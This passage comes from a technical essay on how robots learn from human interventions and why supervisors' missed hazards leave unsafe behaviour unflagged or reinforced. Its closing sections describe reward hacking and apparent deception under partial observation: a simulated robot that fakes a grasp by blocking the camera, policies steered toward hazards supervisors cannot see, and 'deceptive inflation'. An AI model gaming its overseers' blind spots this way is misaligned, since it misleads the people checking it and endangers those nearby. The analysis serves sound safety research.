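If supervisors intervene because of these fears, they may stop robots that are moving strangely but safely. A robot that jerks its hand away from a hot pan might alarm a supervisor more than one that smoothly puts a damaged battery in a drawer. Novices in the tunnel experiment intervened earlier than experienced operators, which is consistent with this. But Molan and colleagues collected ratings and Jang and colleagues collected choices between pictures, so neither study shows how often frightened people would intervene needlessly.

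Strange movement can also be a sign of real danger. *Somatic Safety* (2025), a study of dancers and robot arms, describes someone mistakenly playing a recording made on one robot on another that had less room to move. Over about forty seconds, the people present exchanged glances, made concerned noises, and then pressed the emergency button. They could see that the robot was doing something unexpected without knowing the cause. Training supervisors to ignore unusual movement would therefore be risky. It would be better to also teach them about dangers that don't look unusual.

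### When raters agree because none of them knows

Developers use collections of dangerous scenes to test whether AI models can recognize hazards, perhaps so that the models can monitor robots. Human raters often decide which answers count as correct. If most raters don't know about a hazard, the developers may discard the scene or label it safe.

Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton published one such test, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. They took injury reports from US emergency departments, had an AI model turn them into scenarios, and generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds. Five people rated each video on whether there was a realistic risk of injury, what kind was likely, how severe it would be, and when a robot could last have intervened to prevent it. The researchers required 60% agreement and removed videos that looked unrealistic or for which the raters' intervention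 times had a standard deviation of one second or more. Of the 287 videos that remained, 94 showed a realistic injury and 193 did not. The paper describes the raters only as human raters and does not mention any safety training.

A 60% agreement threshold requires three of five raters to give the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, at least three always do, so the threshold cannot exclude a video from the test if all five answer. If three raters miss a danger, the majority answer is that there isn't one. On a question with more possible answers, such as the type of injury, the votes can split two, two and one, and the video then fails the threshold.

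Suppose that each rater has an independent chance p of recognizing a particular hazard. The chance that at least three out of five recognize it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table shows the results for four values of p. The two lowest are the figures for bleach with vinegar and for chemical hazards on building sites, used only as illustrations.

| Chance that one rater recognizes the hazard | Chance that the majority calls the scene dangerous | Chance that all five call it safe |
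|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Almost zero |
| 60% | 68% | 1% |
| 35% | 24% | 12% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 66% |

Majority voting makes labels more reliable when most people know the hazard, and less reliable otherwise. In the last row, the raters would unanimously choose the wrong label about two-thirds of the time. High agreement therefore cannot show that raters know enough to judge a scene.

The timing rule can also exclude a video because one rater knows more than the others. In a hypothetical video, someone adds descaler to bleach. One rater knows the chemistry and says that the robot must intervene by second 2, before any liquid goes in. The other four realize that something is wrong only when the person starts coughing, and choose second 5. The standard deviation of these answers is more than one second, so the test excludes the video, though it would have kept it if all five had chosen second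 5.

It is unknown how often either problem occurred in ASIMOV-2.0. Because the scenarios began with real injury reports, the researchers could look for cases in which the report described an injury but the raters saw no danger. In some of these cases the video would have failed to show the hazard, but in others the raters might have failed to recognize it.

### Telling annotators what to look for

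GuardianBench reduces the need for annotators to discover hazards themselves. Lu and colleagues took hazards from four sets of safety standards, covering machinery, fire, food hygiene and chemicals. An AI model then wrote a dangerous instruction and a safe one for each scene. Trained experts received the dangerous instruction, a picture of the scene, and a description of the claimed hazard. Their guidelines required them to treat the description as a hypothesis and check it against the picture.

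The experts scored the severity and likelihood of the likely accident, each from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the dangerous instruction only if the product of the two scores was at least 9. Experts who independently rescored some of the scenes reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 on whether the instruction was unsafe. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

If the description explains that mixing descaler and bleach releases chlorine, experts don't have to know this already. They only have to check that both are visible and judge what would happen if the robot mixed them. Their high agreement therefore doesn't show how many would have noticed the danger without the description. Some may also have accepted a claimed hazard too readily, although the guidelines tell them to give a likelihood of 1 if the necessary conditions are missing.

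The threshold removes some serious but unlikely accidents. For example, the researchers would discard a severe injury with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2, because it scores only 8. The experts also did not score the safe instructions separately, so the test could label an instruction safe even if it contained a danger that nobody had thought of. Lu and colleagues did have three automated judges check the instructions without the pictures, but this would not catch a danger that depends on what is in the room.

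Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TSHA*, used GPT-4o for most of the initial work. The model described each indoor scene, suggested possible hazards, and then checked each suggestion against the visible evidence. It rejected suggestions that relied only on general prior knowledge or treated ordinary arrangements as dangerous. This check keeps the test from including every kitchen appliance as a hazard, but it may also remove dangers that look ordinary to anyone without specialist knowledge.

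Two people then audited a 10% sample of the questions and answers. One found that 1.1% of the labels did not fit the evidence, the other found 4.3%, and they agreed on 95% of the items. The auditors could catch only the errors they recognized, so these rates may not account for dangers that neither they nor the model knew about.

TSHA also contains far more hazards of some types than others. Of 12,720 recorded hazards, 59% were electrical hazards or risks of slipping, tripping and falling. Only 156 involved chemicals, poison or gas, 71 were in the category for children and other vulnerable people, and 45 involved machinery, tools or collisions. Three were collisions with robots or other moving devices. Chemical and robot hazards may have been rare in the scenes, which came mostly from ordinary homes, or annotators may have overlooked them. The published counts are consistent with both explanations.

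### Real ambiguity and the blind spots of experts

Consensus rules have a good justification, but they treat an unclear picture and a poorly understood danger in the same way. Jindal and colleagues attribute low agreement in their written scenarios to ambiguity, which is probably often right. Similarly, a few seconds of AI-generated video may not show whether a cup is hot or how far a child is from a ladder. If five careful people cannot agree on what is happening, a test that requires one answer would mostly measure luck. Keeping only clear cases also makes AI models easier to compare.

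Experts would recognize some dangers that ordinary raters miss, but they can miss hazards too. A chemist watching the kitchen robot would stop it from mixing descaler with bleach, but might let it put peanut butter in the lunch of a child with a peanut allergy. The 17 professionals in the construction study had more than 300 years of combined experience, but the study can't show which hazards they overlooked, because everyone else was judged against their list. Uddin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that safety checklists can lead people to look only for what is on the list.

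## What training methods do with moments when nobody intervened

In the kitchen robot's training log, the supervisor's intervention over the cup is flagged 1. Thousands of other steps are flagged 0, including those with the three hazards the supervisor missed. Some training methods discard the steps flagged 0, some train the robot to imitate them, and others treat them as evidence that the supervisor approved.

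### Training only on the corrections

The simplest rule is to leave unflagged steps out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, introduced human-gated DAgger and tested it on driving. The training data from one round are

D = {(o, π_H(x)) : g(x) = 1}

Here g(x) is the intervention flag in state x, o is the part of that state the policy observes, and π_H(x) is the human expert's action. A step with g = 0 adds nothing to the dataset D. If nobody intervenes when the robot pours descaler into bleach, it therefore learns nothing from the mistake and will probably repeat it the next evening.

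The method from Kelly and colleagues does classify the states where nobody intervened. They trained several neural networks on the same data and used the disagreement between their outputs to measure "doubt". They recorded the doubt each time the human took over, and set a safety threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. A state with doubt at or below the threshold counts as safe.

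Suppose the networks' uncertainty in the last four states where the human intervened was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The threshold is then 0.4, so two of those four states count as safe. A hazard the human misses adds no value to the calculation. If the networks were trained on many demonstrations of pouring, their uncertainty about the descaler might be only 0.1, and that state would also count as safe.

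Doubt predicted accidents well in the driving simulation. Cars that started above the doubt threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre, and 20 times as many road departures, as cars that started below it. But the dangers were parked cars and the edge of the road, which the expert could recognize. Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, and *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), which inspired the measure, acknowledges a "conflation of safety and familiarity". It says the two should go together where the expert keeps a margin of safety. Someone who mixes bleach with other cleaning products at home, unaware of the danger, keeps no such margin.

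Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. By that standard, it is unsuitable for all three hazards the kitchen supervisor missed.

### Counting unflagged steps as good enough

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argued that discarding the unflagged steps wastes information, because a supervisor who leaves the robot alone presumably finds its behaviour acceptable. Their longer account, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), gives each action a a cost Q(s, a) in each state s, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs by three rules, where B is the boundary between good enough and bad:

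- For an unflagged step, the loss is max(0, Q(s, a) − B).
- For a step shortly before an intervention, the loss is max(0, B − Q(s, a)).
- For a human action during an intervention, the loss is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′.

Spencer and colleagues set B to 0. If pouring the descaler has a cost of 0.8, the first rule gives a loss of 0.8, and training lowers the cost until it reaches 0, then stops. The method moves the pour from the bad side of the boundary to the acceptable side, though it doesn't train the robot to copy it.

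Training on the unflagged steps can make a robot move more smoothly. Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive round a corner, using HG-DAgger and their own method, which also learns from unflagged steps. Both methods learned to avoid collisions, but the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for a human driver. It had learned mostly from sudden recoveries and had no examples of the smooth driving in between. The expert had instructions to intervene consistently over collisions and jerky steering, both of which are easy to see.

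Another of their experiments more closely resembles supervision by someone who misses hazards. A trained network served as the expert in a driving game and often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states received good labels. Learning, including with HG-DAgger, was fast at first and then levelled off below the expert's standard. Spencer and colleagues think this indicates what a novice supervisor might do. A supervisor who has never heard of chlorine gas could be worse, because they would mislabel every state where the gas is a hazard, whereas the network labelled some of the similar states correctly.

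*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) still makes this assumption and divides an automated car's states in the same way. The assumption is reasonable for judging satisfaction, since a driver who notices nothing wrong is probably satisfied, but it is a weaker basis for judging safety.

### Copying the robot's own steps

Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues present in *Robot Learning on the Job*, trains the policy to imitate the unflagged steps. It uses behaviour cloning with a weight w for each step:

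loss = −w · log π(a | s)

Liu and colleagues weight each step by its type. The weight is the share of training they choose for that type divided by the type's share of the log. Interventions make up half of the training, demonstrations keep their original share, the steps just before an intervention are left out, and the robot's other steps make up the rest.

| Type of step | Share of the log (invented) | Share of training | Weight |
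|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Pouring the descaler falls in the last row and counts for less than half as much as a demonstration, but any positive weight makes training raise the probability of pouring. Liu and colleagues justify the rule by observing that a robot running on its own usually behaves reasonably, which is probably true of most of its steps.

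Liu and colleagues also compared five strategies for choosing what to delete when storage fills up. Deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions first worked best. With only 500 attempts kept (15% of the data for one task), the policy did at least as well as with all the data. This strategy would delete a kitchen evening with no interventions early on, which would stop the robot from copying the pour but also destroy the record of it. A single operator supervised each task, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk.

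Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, object to copying the robot's actions from these moments, since an action can be poor even if nobody intervened. They treat these steps as unlabelled and check what later versions of the policy would do in the same situation. If those versions agree, the newest version's action becomes the centre of a set of acceptable actions, whose radius is the distance between that action and the robot's original one. A robot trained this way picked tomatoes successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 40% for a method that learned from the corrections alone.

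In the descaler example, the later versions have received no correction about bleach and would probably all pour. The new answer would then almost match the old action, so the radius would shrink towards zero and training would steer the robot towards pouring almost exactly as before. Li and colleagues warn that several versions can share an error. Their acceptable set allows for such errors only where the new answer differs from the old action.

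### Inferring approval from a model of the supervisor

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the supervisor's decision itself. In their model, the supervisor compares their own preferred action with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the difference is worth the effort:

P(intervention) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q is now a value, so higher is better. The supervisor's preferred action is a, the robot's expected action is a′, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. For each unflagged step, training adds a loss of −log(1 − ν), where ν is the predicted chance of an intervention, averaged over the actions the supervisor might prefer. Because the policy being trained also serves as the model of the supervisor's preferences, reducing this loss tends to make the policy rate the robot's action nearly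 as highly as the action the supervisor prefers.

In the model, supervisors are somewhat inconsistent but choose actions according to their true value, so an unflagged pour is strong evidence that pouring is harmless. Suppose the robot can either pour the descaler or put it away, the supervisor expects it to pour, and c is 1. If putting it away is better by 4 units, the chance that nobody intervenes is only 1.6%. If both actions are equally good, the chance is 84%. One unflagged pour therefore favours "harmless" over "dangerous" by about 51 to 1.

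If only 35% of supervisors know about the reaction (the figure from the survey on bleach and vinegar) and the rest think both actions equally good, the chance that nobody intervenes in a dangerous pour rises to about 55%, and the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1. A model like MILE could therefore allow for ignorance, but someone would have to specify how common it is for each hazard.

Korkmaz and Bıyık list a different limitation, that people may be wrong about what the robot will do, whereas the kitchen supervisor is wrong about the consequences. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. The task was to fit a block through a hole, so the people could see when it was going wrong.

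### Turning takeovers into failure labels

*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses interventions to train a separate failure detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches at the company Chef Robotics. The detector estimates from camera images and joint positions whether a mistake is under way. In its training data, frames from 1.5 seconds before a takeover to 3 seconds after its start count as failing. Training excludes frames from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, because it is unclear whether the mistake had begun. All other frames count as good.

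A second output estimates progress. In a successful attempt without a takeover, the target for a frame t seconds before the end is 0.99²ᵗ, because the system samples two frames a second. If the kitchen robot used the same rule and poured the descaler ten seconds before finishing, the target for that frame would be 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 out of 1. Training would teach both outputs that the attempt was going well when the robot poured the descaler.

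Sa and colleagues compared a detector trained only on mistakes marked by hand with one that also learned from takeovers. Adding the takeovers raised average precision, a measure of how well the detector ranks failing frames above good ones, from 0.38 to 0.82. The share of mistakes that the detector caught before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%.

They caution that the correct answers in this test also came from interventions, so the precision measures agreement with the operator. A detector that detected hazards the operator missed would score lower as a result. If it raised an alert as the robot poured descaler into bleach and nobody had intervened, the test would record a false alarm.

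The detector can also affect what the robot copies. In one experiment, Sa and colleagues trained the policy without the frames that the detector marked as failing. The robot then completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 when those frames were kept. The difference could easily be chance. Unflagged frames that the detector considered good kept their normal weight in training, and these would usually include the frames showing a missed hazard.

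### Moving a late label

Most of these methods allow for the supervisor's reaction time.

| Method | What it does with the steps before a takeover |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards them, like all the robot's other steps |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Labels the last 15 steps bad, about 3 metres of driving |
| Sirius | Gives the last 15 actions a weight of 0, about 2 seconds |
| ValueFormer | Labels the last 1.5 seconds failing and ignores the 3.5 seconds before that |

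This works well for the cup. If the cup starts to tilt at second 20 and the supervisor takes over at 21.8, ValueFormer's rule labels the robot's behaviour as failing from 20.3, and Sirius gives that behaviour no weight from 19.8. Without the correction, a method that copies the robot's steps would learn to tilt the cup.

A rule like ValueFormer's marks a moment t as failing if a takeover begins within the next λ seconds:

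label(t) = max of flag(u) for t ≤ u ≤ t + λ

If nobody intervenes all evening, every flag is 0, so the maximum is 0 for every t, however large λ is. The method could label the descaler pour as failing only if the supervisor later intervened over something else. If the supervisor intervened over a tilting cup four minutes after the pour, a λ of 240 seconds would label the pour as failing, along with the four minutes of harmless tidying in between.

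*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* uses a more flexible correction. Its method compares pairs of periods of robot operation, one that ended in an intervention and one that did not. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first period as during the second, the method treats the robot's errors in the first as more serious. A cost function trained on many such comparisons can help to identify the harmful steps within a long delay. The policy then learns to copy the supervisor's corrections and to avoid high-cost actions in all states, including those where nobody intervened. The paper reports fewer crashes in simulated driving without a loss of performance.

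These comparisons could do harm when the supervisor misses a hazard. The stretch with the cup ended in an intervention and the stretch with the descaler did not, so training pushes the cost of the cup above the cost of the chlorine. That inference is valid only if the supervisor judges cost correctly, which the method assumes. The researchers also asked human experts about their tolerance after each intervention, but nobody would ask the kitchen supervisor about the descaler, because there was no intervention. The paper notes that unsafe actions may occur in attempts that never trigger an intervention.

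In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor sees a prediction of the robot's path. If the supervisor intervenes, training applies the correction to several of the predicted states as well as the current one. The display may help people recognize a collision sooner, but it would not show chlorine, and if nobody intervenes, there is no correction to apply.

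### Ten thousand segments

To see what unflagged data contain, suppose an engineer divides a log into 10,000 short segments, 200 of them hazardous. Supervisors flag every hazard they recognize and raise no false alarms. The recognition probabilities are invented.

| Kind of hazard | Segments | r | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible collisions | 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 5 |
| Slow-building faults | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | 48 |
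| Hidden dangers | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | | 107 | 93 |

Hazards make up 2% of all segments. Supervisors leave 9,893 segments unflagged, and 93 of those (0.94%) are hazardous. A method that treats every unflagged segment as safe is therefore correct for about 99% of them, which may be why such methods work as well as they do.

The remaining 1% consists mostly of slow-building faults and hidden dangers, which were half of the original 200 hazards but are 88 of the 93 that remain, or 95%. An engineer who checked a few unflagged segments for collisions would find almost none and might conclude that the data were clean.

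Adding a second supervisor reduces the number of missed hazards only from 93 to about 79, if the two judge independently. Together they miss an average of 0.25 collisions, 38.4 slow-building faults, and all 40 hidden dangers. Real supervisors would probably miss more, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

### What a classifier learns from the flags

Let x be everything the robot recorded in a segment, and let h(x) be the chance that a segment with that recording is hazardous. The recognition probability may also depend on x, so write it as r(x). With no false alarms, a segment gets a flag only if it is hazardous and the supervisor recognizes the hazard:

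P(flag = 1 | x) = r(x) · h(x)

A classifier trained on the flags learns this product. Suppose that a share q of the segments with a given recording have flags, and that the classifier outputs f for all of them. The usual training loss is then

−q · log f − (1 − q) · log(1 − f)

This is smallest when f = q, so with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the output approaches r(x) · h(x).

The flags do not identify h in the statistical sense, because situations with different values of h can give the same product. When the robot pours water into a clean bucket, h is 0, so the product is 0. When it pours descaler into bleach in front of a supervisor who doesn't know the chemistry, h is 1 but r is 0, so the product is again 0. Likewise, a situation that is hazardous 2% of the time and always recognized gets as many flags as one that is hazardous 10% of the time and recognized in one case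 out of five.

They do give a lower limit on h(x), which must be at least q because r can't exceed 1. Unless something is known about r, h(x) could be anything from q to 1. If there are false alarms, even the lower limit may not hold.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose robots pour descaler into bleach 1,000 times and nobody intervenes. A standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the intervention rate is below about 0.3%. If supervisors recognize one hazard in five, the hazard rate is below about 1.5%. If they never recognize this hazard, the 1,000 pours provide no information about how dangerous it is.

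The argument applies to any method that learns about danger only from the flags, no matter how large its network is. It also applies to methods that use interventions as the reward for reinforcement learning, as *RLIF* (2023) does.

### When a constant recognition probability allows a correction

Machine learning has a well-known method for data in which some positive examples are labeled and the rest are mixed in with the negatives. Medical records, for example, may list the patients with a diagnosis but not those whose illness went undetected. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to correct for the missing labels if every positive example has the same chance of being labeled. For hazards, that chance is r, and it must be the same for all of them. The classifier's output is then r · h(x), where h(x) is the probability that x is hazardous,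 and dividing by r gives h(x).

They estimate r by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples, which works if those examples are unmistakably positive. Suppose r were 0.535 for all three kinds of hazard in the table. Supervisors would still flag an average of 107 segments, and the classifier would output 0.535 for every clear hazard. The estimate of r would then be correct, and dividing 107 by 0.535 would give the true total of 200.

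With the different values of r in the table, a classifier that can tell the three kinds apart outputs 0.95 for collisions, 0.2 for slow-building faults and 0 for hidden dangers. The average over the flagged segments is

(95 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.2) / 107 ≈ 0.866

Dividing 107 by 0.866 gives about 124 hazards, which is 76 too few. The estimate of r is too high because most flagged segments are collisions, which supervisors recognize easily.

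If the engineer knew r separately for each kind of hazard, they could recover the number of slow-building faults by dividing 12 flags by 0.2 to get 60. The same calculation would fail for the hidden dangers, because 0 divided by 0 has no definite value. The correction can therefore help only with hazards that supervisors sometimes recognize.

### Learning about missed hazards from recognized ones

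A defender of these methods could reply that a robot generalizes from one situation to others. A policy corrected for one hazard may also become more cautious around others that produce similar sensor readings, including some that no supervisor ever recognized.

Suppose the kitchen robot jams objects in plain view 100 times, and supervisors intervene in 95 cases. It also jams objects out of sight 40 times, as when it jams the glass jar against the back of a cupboard, and nobody intervenes. The force reading rises in both cases, so a detector that receives only that reading can't distinguish them and learns their combined intervention rate of 95 out of 140, or 68%. If it raises an alarm above 50%, it will catch the hidden jams too.

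This depends on the numbers. With more than 90 hidden jams, the rate would fall below 50%, and the detector would ignore both kinds of jam. Safe actions that need high force, such as pushing a stiff drawer shut, would also lower the rate. With 40 hidden jams and 60 such pushes, it would be 95 out of 200, or about 48%.

A detector that also receives camera images might do worse, because it can learn that supervisors intervene when the jam is visible and not when it is hidden. With enough data, its output would approach 95% for visible jams and 0% for hidden ones, matching the rates at which supervisors flagged them.

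Generalization from recognized hazards to missed ones therefore works only under fairly specific conditions. Both kinds of hazard must produce a common signal in the robot's inputs, and that signal must be rare in safe running. Generalization also fails if training gives the model both the means and enough examples to learn which hazards supervisors overlook. Methods that discard unflagged steps have an advantage here because they do not train on the hidden jams as examples of good behaviour.

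The ValueFormer experiment offers some support. Sa and colleagues report that the wrist camera's close-up shows a missed grasp several seconds before its effect is visible from above. Their detector raised its alerts a median of 2.4 seconds before the takeover, although the labels marked only the last 1.5 seconds before a takeover as failing, so it may have learned to recognize earlier signs of the same mistakes. The experiment shows that a detector can recognize a mistake before a person does. But an operator eventually recognized every mistake in that comparison, so it doesn't show that a detector can find mistakes a person never sees. All the results come from one task at one sandwich station.

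HG-DAgger's measure of doubt could help in another way, because it can be high in a state where nobody has ever intervened. If the robot has never handled descaler, the networks may disagree about what to do with the bottle, and a cautious system could then stop and ask a person. This would catch the hazard because descaler is unfamiliar, so it would no longer work once the demonstrations included enough descaler.

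Of the kitchen hazards, the policy is most likely to learn to recognize the one involving the jar, provided that it receives the force reading and uses it. It is unlikely to recognize the hazard in the elbow motor if the motor's temperature is not among its inputs. It is also unlikely to learn about the descaler from the supervisor's flags, because the descaler has little in common with a tilting cup or any other danger that prompts this supervisor to act. A policy built on a large language model may have learned from text that mixing acid and bleach releases chlorine, but none of these experiments tested whether it would retain that knowledge after training on evenings when the robot mixed the two and nobody intervened.

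## When training steers a policy toward dangers that supervisors miss

A robot that copies its own unflagged steps will probably keep pouring descaler into bleach about as often as before, because copying adds no incentive to make the mistake more often. Reinforcement learning can do more damage. If interventions lower the reward, training favours whatever behaviour draws the fewest, and that behaviour may be dangerous in a way the supervisor doesn't recognize.

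Suppose a hazard occurs in 10% of a robot's runs. If training merely keeps the hazard, the rate stays near 10%, but if training moves the policy towards it, the rate could climb to 50% or 100% over several rounds without any change in what the supervisor believes.

### A penalty for each intervention

*RLIF* describes reinforcement learning without a reward written for the task. When a supervisor intervenes, the robot's last action before the intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Training maximizes the total reward, which means minimizing the number of interventions.

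The method assumes that people find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the braking shows that the car should never have got into that position, even though it is a poor example of how to drive. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to be a skilled operator. The method also assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly.

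This works well when the supervisor can see what is going wrong. In the paper's tests on a real robot arm, a person supervised with a 3D mouse while the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds. Failure at either task is easy to see.

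The researchers also simulated supervisors with worse judgement. Each supervisor decided when to intervene by estimating the value of the robot's action and of its own. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, a simulated walking robot with a weak operator scored about 103 when these estimates were good and about 34 when they came from poor data. This shows how much the final policy depends on the supervisor knowing when to intervene. It doesn't show a robot moving towards a missed hazard, because the poor estimates did not specifically miss one danger.

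### Two routes to the laundry basket

Suppose the kitchen robot carries wet cloths from the sink to a laundry basket. It can go slowly round the table, which is safe, or reach straight across the worktop and drip water onto the power strip, which its arm hides from the camera.

People tend to intervene when progress stalls. Suppose impatient supervisors interrupt 4% of the slow runs and none of the quick ones, and that in 1% of the quick runs the water causes harm as bad as 100 needless interventions.

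| Route | Runs with an intervention | Average reward in training | Runs with harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, round the table | 4% | −0.04 | 0% | −0.04 |
| Quick, over the power strip | 0% | 0 | 1% | −1 |

Training steers the policy toward the quick route, although its true penalty is 25 times as high. More data would only make the estimates of −0.04 and 0 more precise.

A supervisor might well notice the harm itself, for example if the power strip sparked. But RLIF gives the same penalty for a minor annoyance as for a fire. If supervisors intervened in every run that caused harm, the quick route would average −0.01, still better than −0.04.

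Training favours the slow route instead if supervisors recognize the danger often enough. If water reaches the power strip in every quick run, this happens once the recognition probability, r, exceeds 0.04. So with patient supervisors, training would favour the quick route only if almost nobody recognized the hazard. But if impatient supervisors interrupted 40% of the slow runs, training would favour the quick route even at an r of 0.36.

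The robot also has to discover the quick route. A policy first trained on careful demonstrations of the slow route might never try reaching across the worktop.

### How much an absence of interventions leaves open

In February 2026, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analysed which policies remain once a robot has learned to avoid interventions. They describe each policy by d(s, a), the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the chance of an intervention at that point, the policy's intervention rate is

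I(d) = sum of d(s, a) · φ(s, a) over all states and actions

The achievable policies together form a many-sided shape. Because the formula is a weighted sum, the policies with the fewest interventions make up one face of that shape. That face may be a single corner or much larger.

Suppose the robot can also carry the wet cloths in a bucket, a third route that is safe and that nobody interrupts. Any mixture of the three routes is a point in a triangle with one route at each corner. The intervention rate is 4% at the slow corner and zero along the opposite edge, which joins the bucket to the power strip. Avoiding interventions takes the robot to that edge but doesn't determine where it ends up, and the true value there runs from 0 at the bucket to −1 at the power strip.

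A supervisor who stops every departure from the best possible action leaves only the best policy, while one who stops only a single bad action in one state leaves a huge range of policies, including many that are useless or harmful. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that, whenever more than one pattern of behaviour remains, no rule for choosing between them is best for every possible set of true values. A good choice therefore needs information beyond the interventions.

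An experiment with a simulated lunar lander demonstrates the problem. An automatic supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

A human supervisor would soon notice that a lander isn't landing, and would probably start intervening. The robot that drips water on the power strip still finishes its task, so nothing prompts the supervisor to intervene.

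Removing the penalty for interventions doesn't necessarily stop a policy from learning to avoid them. In another test, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but had the learning algorithm treat each intervention as the end of the task. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that the policy can't collect any later reward when a run ends early. A kitchen robot that earns 1 for delivering the cloths could have the same problem. If an intervention ends the attempt, the slow route earns an average of 0.96 and the quick one earns 1, as long as nobody notices the harm. The researchers avoid this by having the algorithm estimate the reward that would have followed the intervention.

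### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts from an earlier policy, usually one trained on demonstrations, and penalizes the new policy for departing from it. At each step, the quantity to maximize is

−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the earlier one, and D measures how much their choices of action differ in the current state. ω sets the strength of the penalty. If the earlier policy had roughly learned to land, RIFT should produce a policy that avoids interventions while still landing.

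It did this very well in simulation. The table shows the share of successful landings when the supervisor stopped any action that fell too far short of the best one.

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Randomly misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

The misses in the last row were random, so that row doesn't show that RIFT can cope with hazards the supervisor always misses. If a supervisor misses a bad step with probability p, the step's average penalty shrinks from 1 to 1 − p. Even when p is 99%, the penalty is 0.01, which training can detect over enough runs. When the supervisor doesn't know about the chlorine, p is 1 and the penalty is zero.

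Another lander experiment is closer to a missed hazard, because the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal motion. RIFT still landed the craft successfully in many runs, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, which this supervisor never penalized.

RIFT also depends on what the earlier policy already does. For a single choice between the slow and quick routes, its formula has a simple solution:

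new odds of the quick route = old odds × exp(0.04/ω)

| Quick runs under the earlier policy | After RIFT with ω = 0.1 | After RIFT with ω = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

If the earlier policy is safe, a strong penalty for departing from it keeps the robot fairly safe, while a weak one lets it drift a long way. But if the earlier policy already drips water on the power strip in 90% of runs, staying close to it preserves the hazard. RIFT can't reduce the share of quick runs at any setting, because supervisors intervene only on the slow route. Raising the penalty weight ω would also make the robot slower to learn from correct interventions.

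### The hand in front of the camera

When people give feedback by comparing recordings, training can also exploit what they don't see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, presents a method in which people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips. Software fits a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to increase that reward. The method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with only about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

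OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators couldn't judge depth from the picture, so they rewarded what looked like a grasp.

Because the developers had realized that the grasp was false, they could fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI doesn't report how many comparisons it took for the trick to develop or how long it went unnoticed.

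Nothing dangerous happened, and the robot failed at its task rather than completing it unsafely. But a behaviour looked better to a person than it was, and training made it more common, which is the mechanism that matters in the kitchen. The robot can't have copied the behaviour from a person, because nobody had demonstrated it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this kind of failure must occur. Their evaluator sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and compares runs by how good they seem. Each run therefore has a true value, G, and an apparent value, G_obs. The evaluator can make two errors:

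overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Compared with the policy that really is best, the policy that looks best to supervisors shows "deceptive inflation" if it increases the supervisors' average overestimation and looks better as a result. It shows "overjustification" if it reduces their average underestimation but has a lower true value, for example because the robot wastes time proving that it did something properly. Neither definition requires the robot to intend anything.

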